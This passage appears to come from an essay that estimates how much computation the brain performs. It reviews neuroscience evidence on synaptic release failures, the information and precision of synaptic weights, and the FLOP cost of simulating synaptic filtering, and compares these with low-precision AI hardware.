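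Researchers can estimate *N*, *r* and *a* from how responses vary. They alter *r* by changing the calcium in the fluid around the tissue, and record many responses at each calcium level. If *m* is the mean effect, the model implies a variance of *a* × *m* − *m*²/*N*. A plot of the variance against *m* should therefore be a parabola that starts with slope *a* and returns to zero where *m* equals *N* × *a*.

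Bornschein, Schwarze and colleagues (2026), in *Loose coupling between Ca2+ channels and release sensors as a synaptic correlate*, applied this method to connected pairs of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, in mouse brain slices. In the prefrontal cortex, a typical connection had about two release sites, each with a release probability of 0.50. The model predicts that such a connection will fail 25% of the time, and the measured median was 16%. In an area that processes touch, they had earlier found about eight sites per connection, each with a release probability of 0.66. The model predicts almost no failures there, and the median connection had none. But it overestimated the size of the response in that area, predicting a current of 48 picoamps when the median was 29.

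The release probability per site did not differ significantly between the two areas, so most of the difference in reliability came from the number of sites. Neuroscientists still disagree about how many sites a single cortical synapse has. According to *Estimating the Readily-Releasable Vesicle Pool Size at Synaptic Connections in the Neocortex* (Barros-Zulaica, Rahmon and colleagues, 2019), older studies pointed to one site per synapse, while newer ones suggest that a synapse can release several vesicles at once.

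### From the rat hippocampus to the human cortex

Carlsmith cites a textbook range for release probability of less than 0.1 to more than 0.9, even for terminals of broadly similar kinds. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* (Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham, 2020) gives 0.2 to 0.8 as the range of averages in the brain, with recordings from living animals towards the low end.

Hessler, Shirke and Malinow (1993) made one of the first direct measurements of release probability, in *The probability of transmitter release at a mammalian central synapse*. They worked with slices of rat hippocampus and used MK-801, a drug that blocks one type of receptor channel only after the channel has opened. Synapses that release often have their channels blocked sooner, so the speed at which the current shrinks over repeated stimulation shows how often the synapses release. On a single neuron, they found two classes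 of synapse whose release probabilities differed sixfold. The less reliable class still accounted for over half of all transmission. If each release had about the same effect, the unreliable synapses must have outnumbered the reliable ones by more than six to one.

In 1994 Allen and Stevens traced these failures in the hippocampus mainly to chance at the synapse itself, by ruling out three possible experimental artefacts as major causes. They tested whether the electrical pulse had failed to start a spike, whether the spike had died out where the axon branches, and whether the slices were too cold.

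Later researchers could watch single synapses under a microscope. *Release probability increases towards distal dendrites boosting high-frequency signal transfer* describes filling rat hippocampal neurons with a dye that glows when calcium enters. Almost every dendritic spine, a tiny bump on the dendrite, has only one of these synapses, so the team could count how many stimuli made a given spine light up. They used 14 to 30 trials per synapse, which is enough to tell a release probability of 0.2 from 0.8 but not from 0.3.

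Human synapses seem to be more reliable. In *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release*, Molnár, Rózsa and colleagues (2016) used cortex that surgeons had removed to reach deeper tumours. They made one pyramidal neuron fire and recorded the current in a connected inhibitory neuron, then did the same in rats. The table gives the share of spikes that produced no response at four calcium concentrations. The last two columns convert these shares into a release probability for each synapse, assuming that the synapses in a connection are independent and equally reliable, and that each connection has the average number of synapses the team counted, 3.3 in humans and 2.9 in rats.

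| Calcium (millimolar) | Failures per human connection | Failures per rat connection | Implied release per human synapse | Implied release per rat synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 62.8% | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 2.0% | 39.1% | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0% | 26.6% | too high to estimate | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0% | 8.4% | too high to estimate | 0.57 |

The number of release sites explains much of this difference too. The team estimated 6.2 sites per human synapse and 1.6 per rat synapse, with release probabilities per site of 0.33 and 0.17 at 1.5 millimolar calcium. With those averages, the binomial formula gives a 0.92 probability that at least one site releases at a human synapse and 0.26 at a rat synapse. The rat figure agrees well with the table, but the human figure is higher than the table's, perhaps because a few weak connections produced most of the failures.

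*Strong and reliable synaptic communication between pyramidal neurons* reports the same pattern for connections between pyramidal neurons, with a failure rate of 0% in tissue from the human temporal lobe and 25% in the matching area of the mouse. These rates are again for whole connections, which have about two to four synapses in both rodents and humans, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. If a connection has three synapses, a 25% failure rate means that each mouse synapse releases transmitter about 37% of the time. Each human synapse would have to release perhaps 80% of the time for the whole connection to fail so rarely that the recordings could miss it.

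These experiments probably overstate reliability in a living person. *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons* (de Kock and Feldmeyer, 2023) notes that most slice recordings use 2 millimolar calcium, whereas the fluid around the human brain can have as little as 1.2. According to the table above, at 1.2 millimolar a human synapse would release transmitter for about half of the spikes that reach it, and a rat synapse for about a fifth.

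de Kock and Feldmeyer also warn that electrodes can miss weak connections, much as they miss quiet neurons. The connections in these studies may therefore be stronger than most. Eichler, Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, describe an electron-microscope reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of human cortex in which most connected pairs shared only one synapse. A single synapse has no neighbours to cover for it when it fails.

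The tissue may not be typical either, because it all comes from people who needed brain surgery. *Layer V Neocortical neurons from individuals With drug-resistant epilepsy* reports several changes in patients' synapses, including in how they respond to rapid series of spikes. A release probability of 0.25 is reasonable for rodents, but a value nearer 0.5 may be better for the human cortex.

### The information that failures lose

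We can work out how much information gets through an unreliable synapse. Divide time into bins of 5 milliseconds, and let *q* be the probability that a spike arrives in a given bin. At 1 Hz, *q* is 0.005. The synapse releases with probability *p* when a spike arrives and never releases otherwise. The calculation uses binary entropy,

h(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*)

which is the average number of bits needed to record whether something with probability *x* has happened. Releases occur in a fraction *qp* of the bins, so a record of them contains h(*qp*) bits per bin. Part of that is noise from the synapse. Each time a spike arrives, the synapse in effect tosses a coin, and the outcome adds h(*p*) bits that have nothing to do with the sending neuron. Subtracting this noise leaves

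bits passed per bin = h(*qp*) − *q* × h(*p*)

Rusakov and colleagues use a formula of the same form to relate one neuron's spikes to another's. With *q* = 0.005 and *p* = 0.25, it gives 0.01386 − 0.00406 = 0.0098 bits per bin, which divided by *q* is 2.0 bits per arriving spike. A synapse that never failed would transmit 9.1 bits per spike.

| Release probability | Bits per arriving spike | Bits per release |
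|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.7 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| 0.9 | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

The number of bits per release changes little because a release proves that a spike arrived in that bin, however unreliable the synapse is. An empty bin provides almost no information in any case, since 99.5% of bins have no spike. Narrower bins raise all the figures without changing the ratio much. With 1-millisecond bins, the 2.0 and 9.1 bits become 2.5 and 11.4. Real synapses transmit a little less information than this because they sometimes release vesicles when no spike has arrived, as *Short-term synaptic depression can increase the rate of information transfer* mentions.

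### Should failed events count for less?

The simplest adjustment would multiply the FLOPs per event by the release probability. At *p* = 0.25, each event would count as a quarter of a FLOP, and the standard count would fall to 2.5e13 FLOP/s. *Columnar Architecture Improves Noise Robustness in a Model Cortical Network* gives this some support. It describes a simulated cortex whose weak synapses often failed, as they do in animals. Making every synapse reliable produced 8 to 9% more spikes but made the network no better at coping with noise, so the missing releases would have contributed nothing useful, at least in that model.

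The one-FLOP model already accounts for failures, because *w* is an average over releases and failures. A program that adds *w* for each spike does one addition whether or not the real synapse would have released a vesicle. To skip the additions for failures, it would first have to compute which spikes would fail, and that takes operations too. Counting vesicles instead of spikes wouldn't reliably lower the total either, because Molnár and colleagues found averages of about two vesicles per spike at human synapses and about 0.27 at rat synapses.

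The discount makes more sense for replacement cost, since a machine doing the brain's work might not need the events that fail. Whether it would need them depends on what function the failures serve, and neuroscientists have several theories about that.

#### Saving energy

*Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* examines why a neuron would send a spike to a synapse that then fails to release transmitter. Part of the reason is that the same spike goes to many synapses. With 1,000 synapses and a release probability of 0.25, about 250 release, so the energy spent sending the spike along the axon isn't wasted. Each failure also saves the energy that the receiving cell would have used to pump ions back out. Lennie estimates that the currents at receiving synapses account for about half the energy used by a spike.

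Saving energy makes sense only if the lost information matters little. In the table above, a perfectly reliable synapse passes the most bits per spike and per release, so failures have no benefit for a synapse considered alone. Levy and Baxter (2002) considered the whole receiving neuron. As Rusakov and colleagues explain their argument, a neuron has about a thousand inputs but only one output, so it has to discard nearly all the information it receives anyway. At the standard count of 1,000 events a second, with 2.0 bits each, a neuron receives up to 2,000 bits a second, while an output of one spike a second can carry only about 9 bits a second. Even with three-quarters of the releases missing, the neuron can still receive over 200 times more information than it can pass on.

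For realistic firing rates, the release probability that gives the most information per release then falls between 0.2 and 0.8, much like the measured values. This match is encouraging but doesn't prove that evolution selected failures for this reason. There is more direct evidence that synapses favour efficiency in the size of their currents, which is a separate feature from release failures. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes earlier experiments on the synapse that relays signals from the eye to the thalamus. Larger currents there would have passed on more information in total, but less for each unit of energy. Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, told Carlsmith that there is "no proof" that synapses are random in order to save energy.

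Levy and Baxter's argument, if correct, explains why failures do little harm, but it doesn't justify the one-for-one count. If a neuron can lose most of its input without much effect on its output, a well-designed replacement could probably use fewer operations too.

#### Sampling and uncertainty

Other theories treat the randomness of release as part of the computation. Some problems are easiest to solve by sampling, which means generating many random possibilities and counting which come up most often. In *Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired Learning Machines*, Neftci, Pedroni and colleagues (2015) built artificial networks in which each synapse passed on a spike with a fixed probability. The failures supplied all the randomness for sampling. They also kept the networks from relying too heavily on particular connections during learning. The networks learned to recognise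 handwritten digits with an error rate of 4.4%, better than earlier spiking networks that learned in a similar way. On this theory, failure is one of the two outcomes of a useful random choice, so it would be wrong to give a failed event no value.

A related idea is that a synapse's variability reflects uncertainty about what its weight should be, so a synapse would vary more when there is less evidence about its weight. The title of *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses* suggests that synapses that merely save energy could show the same pattern, which would make the idea hard to test.

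Noise can also help a neuron whose input is slightly too weak to make it fire. In a simulation by Rusakov and colleagues, 50 synapses with a release probability of 0.5 rarely made a hippocampal neuron fire. Adding a 5% variation in the strength of each release produced many more spikes. But making the neuron more excitable worked even better, and they conclude that it would be best to remove the noise and set the threshold correctly. They think noise may still be useful in practice, because learning keeps changing input strengths and the threshold can never be exactly right.

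These models show that a brain could use random failures, but not that it does. A computer could produce equally good randomness in one place instead of at every synapse.

#### Averaging over many synapses

Many unreliable synapses can have a reliable combined effect. If *n* spikes arrive together at synapses of equal strength, each with release probability *p*, the random variation in their combined effect, as a fraction of the average, is √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)). At *p* = 0.25, that is 173% for one spike, 17% for a hundred and 5% for a thousand. The synapse between nerve and muscle likewise produces a dependable response from many unreliable release sites.

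Averaging preserves the total but loses the separate contributions, so it works well when the neuron's response depends on how many inputs are active and badly when it depends on which ones. It also uses many events to produce one accurate number. A program that used the average weights would get that number without noise, and might need only a few operations if it could treat the hundred inputs as a group. If we are counting the operations needed to replace the synapses, averaging is therefore better evidence for a value below one FLOP per event than for a value above it.

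### What it costs to simulate the randomness

A simulation that reproduces the failures has to draw a random number for each event and compare it with *p*. This may hardly change the FLOP count, because computers usually generate random numbers with integer arithmetic, but the processor still has to perform these steps. Christiano told Carlsmith that sampling from an approximation of the binomial distribution would take little computation, even for a synapse with several release sites.

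If the simulation only has to match the statistics, it can avoid most of the random draws. Neftci and colleagues show that the combined input from many synapses is close to a bell curve, with a mean of *p* times the sum of the active weights and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) times the sum of their squares. A program can keep those two sums and draw one random number for the whole neuron. This takes two additions per event if the program stores the squares in advance. Their rule of thumb is that the approximation is good when *np* and *n*(1 − *p*) are both above 5, where *n* is the number of spikes. At *p* = 0.25 this requires more than 20 spikes, which take about 20 milliseconds to arrive at the standard count. Over shorter periods the program would need separate draws.

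Carlsmith guesses that randomness adds little to the FLOPs needed, partly because many neural network models leave it out. That is some evidence that tasks don't require it, although modellers may also omit it from habit. De Schutter, however, considered it an open question whether a simple distribution is enough to model the randomness, or whether the brain manipulates it in more complex ways.

A synapse's release probability, *p*, changes with its recent activity, and de Kock and Feldmeyer list several chemicals, including acetylcholine and serotonin, that raise or lower it. A model that included these effects would have to calculate *p* before each draw, which could easily take more computation than the draw itself.

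## How many bits a synaptic weight carries

In the one-FLOP model, a synaptic event adds the weight *w* to a running total. The more precisely the program has to store *w*, the more circuitry that addition needs. If a synapse can hold only a few distinguishable weights, 32-bit arithmetic is wasteful, and some people conclude that an event is equivalent to far less than a FLOP.

Random release makes a synapse's responses vary so much that finding its precision from recordings is slow, so anatomists measure its size instead. A strong synapse has more receptors, more docked vesicles and a larger spine head (the rounded end of the spine) than a weak one, and these features are closely correlated.

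### Pairs of synapses with a shared history

An axon sometimes forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same spikes, and the same stretch of dendrite responds. If a synapse's size depends on its past activity, the two should grow to the same size, so any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets synaptic weights.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, looked for such pairs in electron-microscope images of CA1, a part of the hippocampus, from three adult rats. In one rat they reconstructed all 449 synapses in a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of tissue, 287 of them on spines that lay wholly inside the block. Across the three rats they found 20 pairs, but excluded three that all involved one unusual axon terminal touching three spines, leaving 17.

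The coefficient of variation (CV) for each pair is the standard deviation of the two head volumes divided by their mean. The median CV was 0.083, and pairs of small synapses matched as closely as pairs of large ones. When one axon contacted two different dendrites, the CV was 0.39, and those synapses were no more alike than random pairs.

The largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. To find how many sizes fit into that range, the team treated each size as a bell curve with a CV of 0.083 and let neighbouring curves overlap by 31%. Someone who measured one synapse would then assign it to the right curve 69% of the time. The central 69% of a bell curve extends 1.015 standard deviations either side of the mean, so

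ratio of neighbouring sizes = 1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015 ≈ 1.17

number of sizes = log(60) / log(1.17) ≈ 26

bits = log₂(26) ≈ 4.7

The 69% threshold is a convention from perception experiments and allows many mistakes. Raising it to 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the exact choice makes little difference.

People sometimes misquote 4.7 bits as 4.7 states. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, for example, cites Bartol and colleagues for "roughly 4.7 distinguishable states per synapse". A synapse with 4.7 states would store only 2.2 bits.

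### Fewer sizes in other places

The figure comes from only seventeen pairs in one part of the rat brain, yet people apply it to the whole human brain. The number of sizes also depends heavily on the largest and smallest spines in the sample. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same block of tissue and found that adding one very large spine from an older study would raise the number to 39.

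Their own method sorts all the spine heads by volume and starts a new bin whenever the next head is too large to match the smallest one in the current bin. This gives 24 bins, with a standard error of 5.4. Including the extra spine would add only one more bin. If all 24 sizes were equally common, a synapse would store 4.6 bits. Some sizes are more common than others, which lowers the figure to 4.1 bits.

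Samavat and colleagues also reported a median CV of 0.12 for the ten pairs in the block, whereas the earlier paper reported 0.083 for all 17. Much of the difference may come from their formula for the standard deviation, which corrects for small samples. With only two values, the correction makes the standard deviation 1.41 times larger, and 0.083 × 1.41 is 0.117. Putting 0.12 into the 2015 formula gives 19 sizes, or 4.2 bits.

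The figures for the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, are much lower. Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*, found 6.5 sizes there, or 2.7 bits. They also stimulated the axons on one side of the brain strongly enough to cause long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses. Half an hour later, the synapses on that side had 12.9 sizes, or 3.7 bits.

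But in the unstimulated tissue, the pairs that shared an axon and a dendrite had a median CV of 0.46, the same as random pairs. A shared history apparently didn't make synapses more alike, so we can't use the pairs to measure how precisely activity sets a weight. The figure of 6.5 sizes mostly reflects how widely the sizes are spread. The group's newer method lowers the figures further. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation (Learning)* gives 5 sizes and 2 bits for the unstimulated dentate gyrus, and *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* gives 3 bits half an hour after potentiation and 2.7 bits after two hours.

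An independent estimate is also below 4.7 bits. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected published spine measurements from several mammals, including humans. They took the noise to be the small random changes in size that molecular fluctuations cause, rather than estimating it from pairs of spines, and calculated how much information the spread of sizes could hold above that noise. The result was about 2.3 to 3.5 bits for spine volume and area, or 5 to 11 distinguishable sizes.

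More direct evidence contradicts the assumption that synapses with the same history should match. In *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling*, Dvorkin and Ziv (2016) grew rat cortical neurons in a dish and fluorescently labeled a protein at the synapses, so that brightness tracked size. They photographed the synapses every half hour for days. Over two days, the gap between a synapse's largest and smallest size averaged 37% of its mean size. Size changes had a correlation of only 0.17 between synapses that shared an axon and a receiving neuron, and 0.06 between synapses from different axons. They estimated that a synapse's particular history of activity caused about 40% of the changes and that about half were spontaneous.

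If synapses in a living brain drift that much, many of the distinguishable sizes store no information. But neurons in a dish may behave differently from those in a brain, and the close matches in CA1 would be hard to explain if sizes there drifted as much.

### Two levels or a continuum

Some researchers suspect that a synapse works more like a switch, with only two stable levels. In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022) mapped 1,960 synapses among 334 neurons in mouse visual cortex. In 160 cases, one neuron had exactly two synapses on another, often on different branches.

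The sizes of these 320 synapses fitted two overlapping groups, one with typical volumes nearly five times those of the other. The team estimated that 49% of pairs had both synapses in the small group, 33% had both in the large group, and only 18% had one in each. When both synapses were in the same group, the exact size of one did not help predict the exact size of the other.

By the reasoning that gave 4.7 bits in CA1, only the part of a synapse's size that it shares with its partner can record their history. Here the partners share only whether they are small or large, which is at most one bit. The team suspects that spontaneous fluctuations cause much of the remaining variation, though activity in the immediate neighbourhood of each synapse could also cause it.

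The statistical evidence for two separate peaks was fairly weak (p = 0.04). The pattern also disappeared when the team included synapses from axons whose cell bodies lay outside the block. They think mixing different types of neuron hides the pattern. Until someone finds it between other types, it may be specific to this one kind of connection.

| Synapses | Source | Distinguishable sizes | Bits |
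|---|---|---|---|
| Rat CA1 | Bartol and colleagues | 26 | 4.7 |
| Rat CA1, reanalysed | Samavat and colleagues | 24 | 4.1 to 4.6 |
| Rat dentate gyrus | Bromer and colleagues | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Rat dentate gyrus after potentiation | Bromer and colleagues | 12.9 | 3.7 |
| Several mammals and brain regions | Karbowski and Urban | 5 to 11 | 2.3 to 3.5 |
| Mouse visual cortex, paired synapses | Dorkenwald and colleagues | 2, plus graded variation | at most 1 shared |

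Synapses with few levels may still store memories well. In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) calculated that a neuron with such synapses could store about as much as one with continuous weights, as long as it had fewer than a certain number of synapses. That limit is comparable to the number of synapses per neuron in real brains.

We also can't multiply the bits per synapse by 1e14 synapses to get the brain's memory capacity. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* explains that the logarithm of the number of states is only an upper limit. An observer could reach that limit by inspecting every synapse directly, but the brain has to retrieve its memories through spikes.

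### How precise is a single event?

A synapse can have a precise average effect even though release fails so often that one event reveals little about the weight. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many spikes it would take to average out this randomness. If *p* is the release probability,

number of spikes = (1 − *p*) / (*p* × CV²)

With *p* = 0.25 and a CV of 0.083, this comes to 435 spikes, or just over seven minutes at 1 Hz. At *p* = 0.1 it would take 22 minutes. The team suggests that the chemistry inside the spine averages over periods this long when it adjusts the synapse's size. Such averaging is too slow for a neuron that has to respond within a fraction of a second.

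This suggests that a simulation could store weights coarsely. If a program allowed only five weights, spread over the 60-fold range so that each is 2.3 times the one below, rounding to the nearest one would change a typical weight by about 24%. When spikes reach a hundred synapses of similar strength at once, most of these errors cancel and the total is off by about 2.4%. Random release already makes that total vary by 17%, so the rounding would hardly be noticeable. But release noise averages out when a neuron receives the same input many times, while rounding errors stay the same, so finer weights could still help in that case.

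The neuroscientist Christof Koch gives a higher figure for the precision of a neuron's membrane voltage, 6 to 7 bits (64 to 128 distinguishable levels). This doesn't conflict with a lower figure for the weight, because the voltage is the combined result of many events, and a sum of many coarse numbers can take many more values than any one of them.

### What low precision saves

A chip multiplies two floating-point numbers by adding their exponents and multiplying their significands, which hold the significant digits. Each significand consists of the stored fraction bits plus a leading 1 that the format omits to save space. The simplest circuit multiplies each bit of one significand by each bit of the other, as in long multiplication, then adds the partial products.

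| Format | Significand bits | Partial products | Reduction from 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 24 | 576 | none |
| 16-bit (half precision) | 11 | 121 | 5 times |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 8 | 64 | 9 times |
| 8-bit (3 fraction bits) | 4 | 16 | 36 times |
| 4-bit (1 fraction bit) | 2 | 4 | 144 times |

Synapse sizes in CA1 suit a floating-point format fairly well, because the steps between distinguishable sizes grow in proportion to the size. Bartol and colleagues' figures imply about 4.5 distinguishable sizes per doubling in volume. A format with two fraction bits has four numbers per doubling, and three exponent bits are enough for a 60-fold range, so five bits would nearly match the measured precision. The format needs no sign bit for each synapse, because a neuron's synapses on other cells are generally all excitatory or all inhibitory.

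The one-FLOP model treats a synaptic event as an addition, and additions benefit much less from low precision than multiplications do. These figures therefore don't support the large discount against a 32-bit FLOP that they would if the event were a multiplication. The circuitry for adding whole numbers grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits, and the running total needs more bits than the weights. In the 8-bit format above, the next number after 16 is 18, so adding 0.9 to a total of 16 leaves it at 16, and a program adding a thousand small weights this way could lose most of them. Chips avoid this by multiplying in a short format and keeping the total in a longer one, often 32 bits. Adding a thousand of the five-bit weights exactly could take 18 bits, which is over half of 32.

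AI hardware has also moved towards the precision of synapses. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* lists 4-bit arithmetic for running AI models on Nvidia's B200 (2024) and R200 (2026) chips. It also lists training on the R200 in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. In NVFP4, each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor, so a number takes up about 4.5 bits, close to the estimate for a CA1 synapse. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in 8-bit floating point, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 with most of their weights in a 4-bit format. Many systems still use 16 bits for at least some calculations, and training usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights so that rounding doesn't erase small corrections.

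The claim that a synaptic event counts as far less than one FLOP was more convincing when a FLOP meant 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. If Freitas had divided the brain's bits per second by 4 instead of 64, he would have counted each event as a quarter of a FLOP. If he had also used 4.7 bits per event, he would have counted it as slightly more than one. Neither figure is a good guide to the number of operations, but anyone who argues that an event counts as less than a FLOP because synapses are imprecise now has to specify the FLOP's precision.

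### Does a synapse perform a multiply-add?

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jake Cannell argues that a synaptic event does about the same work as a low-precision multiply-accumulate. In his view, a synapse has to store a weight, apply it to the incoming signal, pass on the result and occasionally adjust the weight. Artificial neural networks do the same, and experience with them suggests that weights and signals need only a few bits, though more than one. He thinks the long-term record of a weight needs about 8 bits because it accumulates many small, noisy corrections. On this basis, he estimates that the brain does 1e14 to 1e15 multiply-accumulates a second.

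Cannell also argues that the physical scale of a synapse fits this description. An analog device represents a number by the amount of something, such as electric charge. If *n* particles carry the signal independently, their number varies randomly by about √*n*, so the device can distinguish roughly √*n* levels. Eight bits means 256 levels, which requires about 65,000 particles, and Cannell uses a round figure of 100,000. By the same rule, the 26 synapse sizes in CA1 would require only about 700 particles.

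A release involves about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, which would allow 100 levels, or 6.6 bits. But a signal is only as precise as the noisiest step it passes through. Bartol and colleagues mention that a spine has 2 to 20 receptors of one important type, with only a few open at any time. Counting molecules therefore can't establish that an event has 8-bit precision, and the fact that release often fails suggests that it has much less.

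Critics object that a synapse does not perform a multiply-add just because a multiply-add can approximate its noisy behavior. Digital circuits also have noisy parts, but each gate restores its output to a clean 0 or 1, so small errors don't build up. By contrast, nothing guarantees that a synapse will behave like a multiplier outside the conditions used to fit the model.

The mismatch can be fairly large even in ordinary conditions. The current through an excitatory synapse depends on how far the neuron's voltage is from about 0 millivolts. That gap is 70 millivolts at rest and 55 near the firing threshold, so the same release produces about 21% less current near the threshold. In CA1, where synapses come in 26 sizes, this is equivalent to shrinking the synapse by one and a half sizes. A simple model can correct for this with little extra computation by adding up the active weights first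 and multiplying the total by the voltage gap once.

The critics are right that a synaptic transmission is not identical to a floating-point operation. But we can still count it as one multiply-add when estimating the computation needed to simulate a neuron, as long as the substitution doesn't change the neuron's output too much. Cannell's comparison with artificial networks makes it plausible that this condition holds, but doesn't demonstrate it for real neurons. He also suggests that some synapses respond to the precise timing of spikes, which would give them a graded input to multiply instead of an all-or-nothing one.

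The critics also point out that engineers can remove many connections in a large artificial network with little effect on what it does, and they expect the same of the brain. Cannell replies that multiplications by zero still count toward a graphics chip's FLOPs, and he counts the brain's operations the same way.

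## Synapses that filter signals over time

The one-FLOP model treats a spike's effect as an instant jump in voltage that is the same size every time. At a real synapse, the current that follows a release lasts for milliseconds, and its size depends on how recently other spikes arrived. The synapse therefore acts as what engineers call a filter, a device that reshapes a signal over time, and a single addition omits this filtering.

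### A curve instead of a jump

When neurotransmitter opens ion channels, ions can cross the membrane more easily. Neuroscientists measure this ease as the synaptic conductance. The channels close again at random moments, so the conductance falls roughly exponentially:

*g*(*t*) = *g*₀ × e^(−*t*/τ)

Here *t* is the time since the channels opened, *g*₀ is the conductance at that moment, and τ, the time constant, is the time the conductance takes to fall to 37% of its starting value. Channels also take a little time to open, so modellers subtract a fast exponential from a slower one, which gives a curve that rises smoothly and then falls. Engineers call this a second-order filter because a program must store two numbers to compute it.

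Synaptic inputs can combine over a longer period if their effects fade more slowly. Suppose two groups of synapses each raise a neuron's voltage by 10 millivolts, and the neuron fires at 15 millivolts above rest. If each effect fades with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, the neuron fires if the two groups are active within about 14 milliseconds of each other. With a time constant of 5 milliseconds, they have to be active within about 3.5 milliseconds. A program that added the voltage increases without letting them fade would make the neuron fire no matter how far apart the inputs arrived.

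Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist then at Google DeepMind, told Carlsmith that a model without the curve's shape will give the wrong output, because incoming spikes have to coincide and add up properly (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*). But he doubted that a model needs the exact shape or has to recompute it every time, and he expected that modellers could simplify this calculation or leave it out. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, did not think models need the details of synaptic conductances. Shaul Druckmann was more cautious, pointing to NMDA receptors, whose slow channels make a neuron's response to its inputs more complicated.

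These views are closer than they look, because a model without conductances can still respond to timing. A neuron's voltage leaks back towards rest, and modellers usually count that leak as part of the firing decision. Suppose the voltage leaks with a time constant of 20 milliseconds and the synaptic current decays with one of 3 milliseconds, the default in NESTML's *tsodyks_synapse*, a ready-made model for brain simulations. The voltage then peaks about 7 milliseconds after the spike, at 72% of the height of an instant jump. Replacing the current with a jump therefore makes the effect too early and too large, but the error is moderate here and much larger for slow receptors.

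Some networks could not work without the filter. *Extending the Neural Engineering Framework* describes a way to design networks of spiking neurons in which the synaptic filter is the main thing that carries information from one moment to the next. For example, a network can keep a running total of its input by sending its output back to itself. The stored value fades as it passes through the synapses, and the feedback replaces exactly what was lost. If the network is designed for synapses with a time constant of 100 milliseconds but the actual time constant is 50 milliseconds, it adds up its input twice as fast as it should.

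### Sarpeshkar's budget

In his 2010 book *Ultra Low Power Bioelectronics*, Sarpeshkar counted at least one FLOP for multiplying the spike by the weight, 40 for this curve (a second-order filter lasting 20 milliseconds), and at least 10 for learning, or about 50 FLOPs per event. With 2.4e14 synapses each receiving 5 spikes a second, there are 1.2e15 events per second, and the total is 6e16 FLOP/s. He also allowed 1,200 FLOPs each time a neuron fires, but this adds about 1%.

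Sarpeshkar offered the total as a lower bound, although it is 600 times the standard count. He counted 12 times as many events and gave each one 50 times the standard value. The firing rate he assumed, 5 Hz, is well above what Lennie's energy budget allows for the cortex.

Neither Carlsmith nor Marblestone was sure how Sarpeshkar arrived at 40 FLOPs. One calculation that gives this number follows the curve for 20 milliseconds in 1-millisecond steps, using one multiplication per step to shrink each of the two stored numbers (20 × 2 = 40). But if 20 milliseconds is the time constant, a program that stopped there would cut the curve off while it was still large. Following it until only about 5% was left would take 60 steps, or 120 FLOPs.

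If that is where the 40 came from, it is the price of calculating every synapse's curve separately, which a program can usually avoid.

### One decaying number for a thousand synapses

Two exponentials with the same time constant add up to another exponential with that time constant. A program can therefore use one number, *G*, for the total conductance of all the synapses on a neuron. Every millisecond, the program multiplies *G* by a fixed fraction to make it decay. When a spike arrives at a synapse with weight *w*, the program adds *w* to *G*, so handling the spike again takes one addition.

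At the standard count, updating a separate conductance for each synapse every millisecond would take 1,000 multiplications per event. With a shared *G*, the program does 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions a second for each neuron, or 2 FLOPs for each of the neuron's 1,000 events. A shared second-order curve needs two multiplications and an addition every millisecond, which brings the total to 4 FLOPs per event.

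The saving grows with the number of events each neuron receives. Lennie's figures imply that a cortical neuron has about 17,000 synapses and receives about 2,800 events a second. At that rate, maintaining a second-order curve adds only about one FLOP per event, for a total of about two.

Simulators already use this shortcut. In the NESTML model, a synapse passes the neuron a single number for each spike, and the neuron computes the rest of the curve. This works as intended only if every synapse on the neuron has the same time constant. *Neuromorphic VLSI second-order synapse* (Aggarwal and Horiuchi, 2015) describes a hardware circuit that uses the same idea. Its output current is proportional to the number of incoming spikes, so one circuit can replace several parallel synapses.

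Neurons have several types of receptor with different time constants, and each type needs its own shared variable. Four types, each with a second-order curve, would take 12 FLOPs every millisecond, or 13 per event including the addition. Sharing variables also assumes that the inputs add linearly. A stretch of dendrite that responds nonlinearly to its own inputs needs its own set of variables, so the FLOPs spent updating them are divided among fewer events.

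If a shared variable gives the neuron exactly the same total current, a simulation doesn't need extra operations to compute a separate curve for each synapse, even though each synapse may physically produce its own.

### How recent spikes change the response

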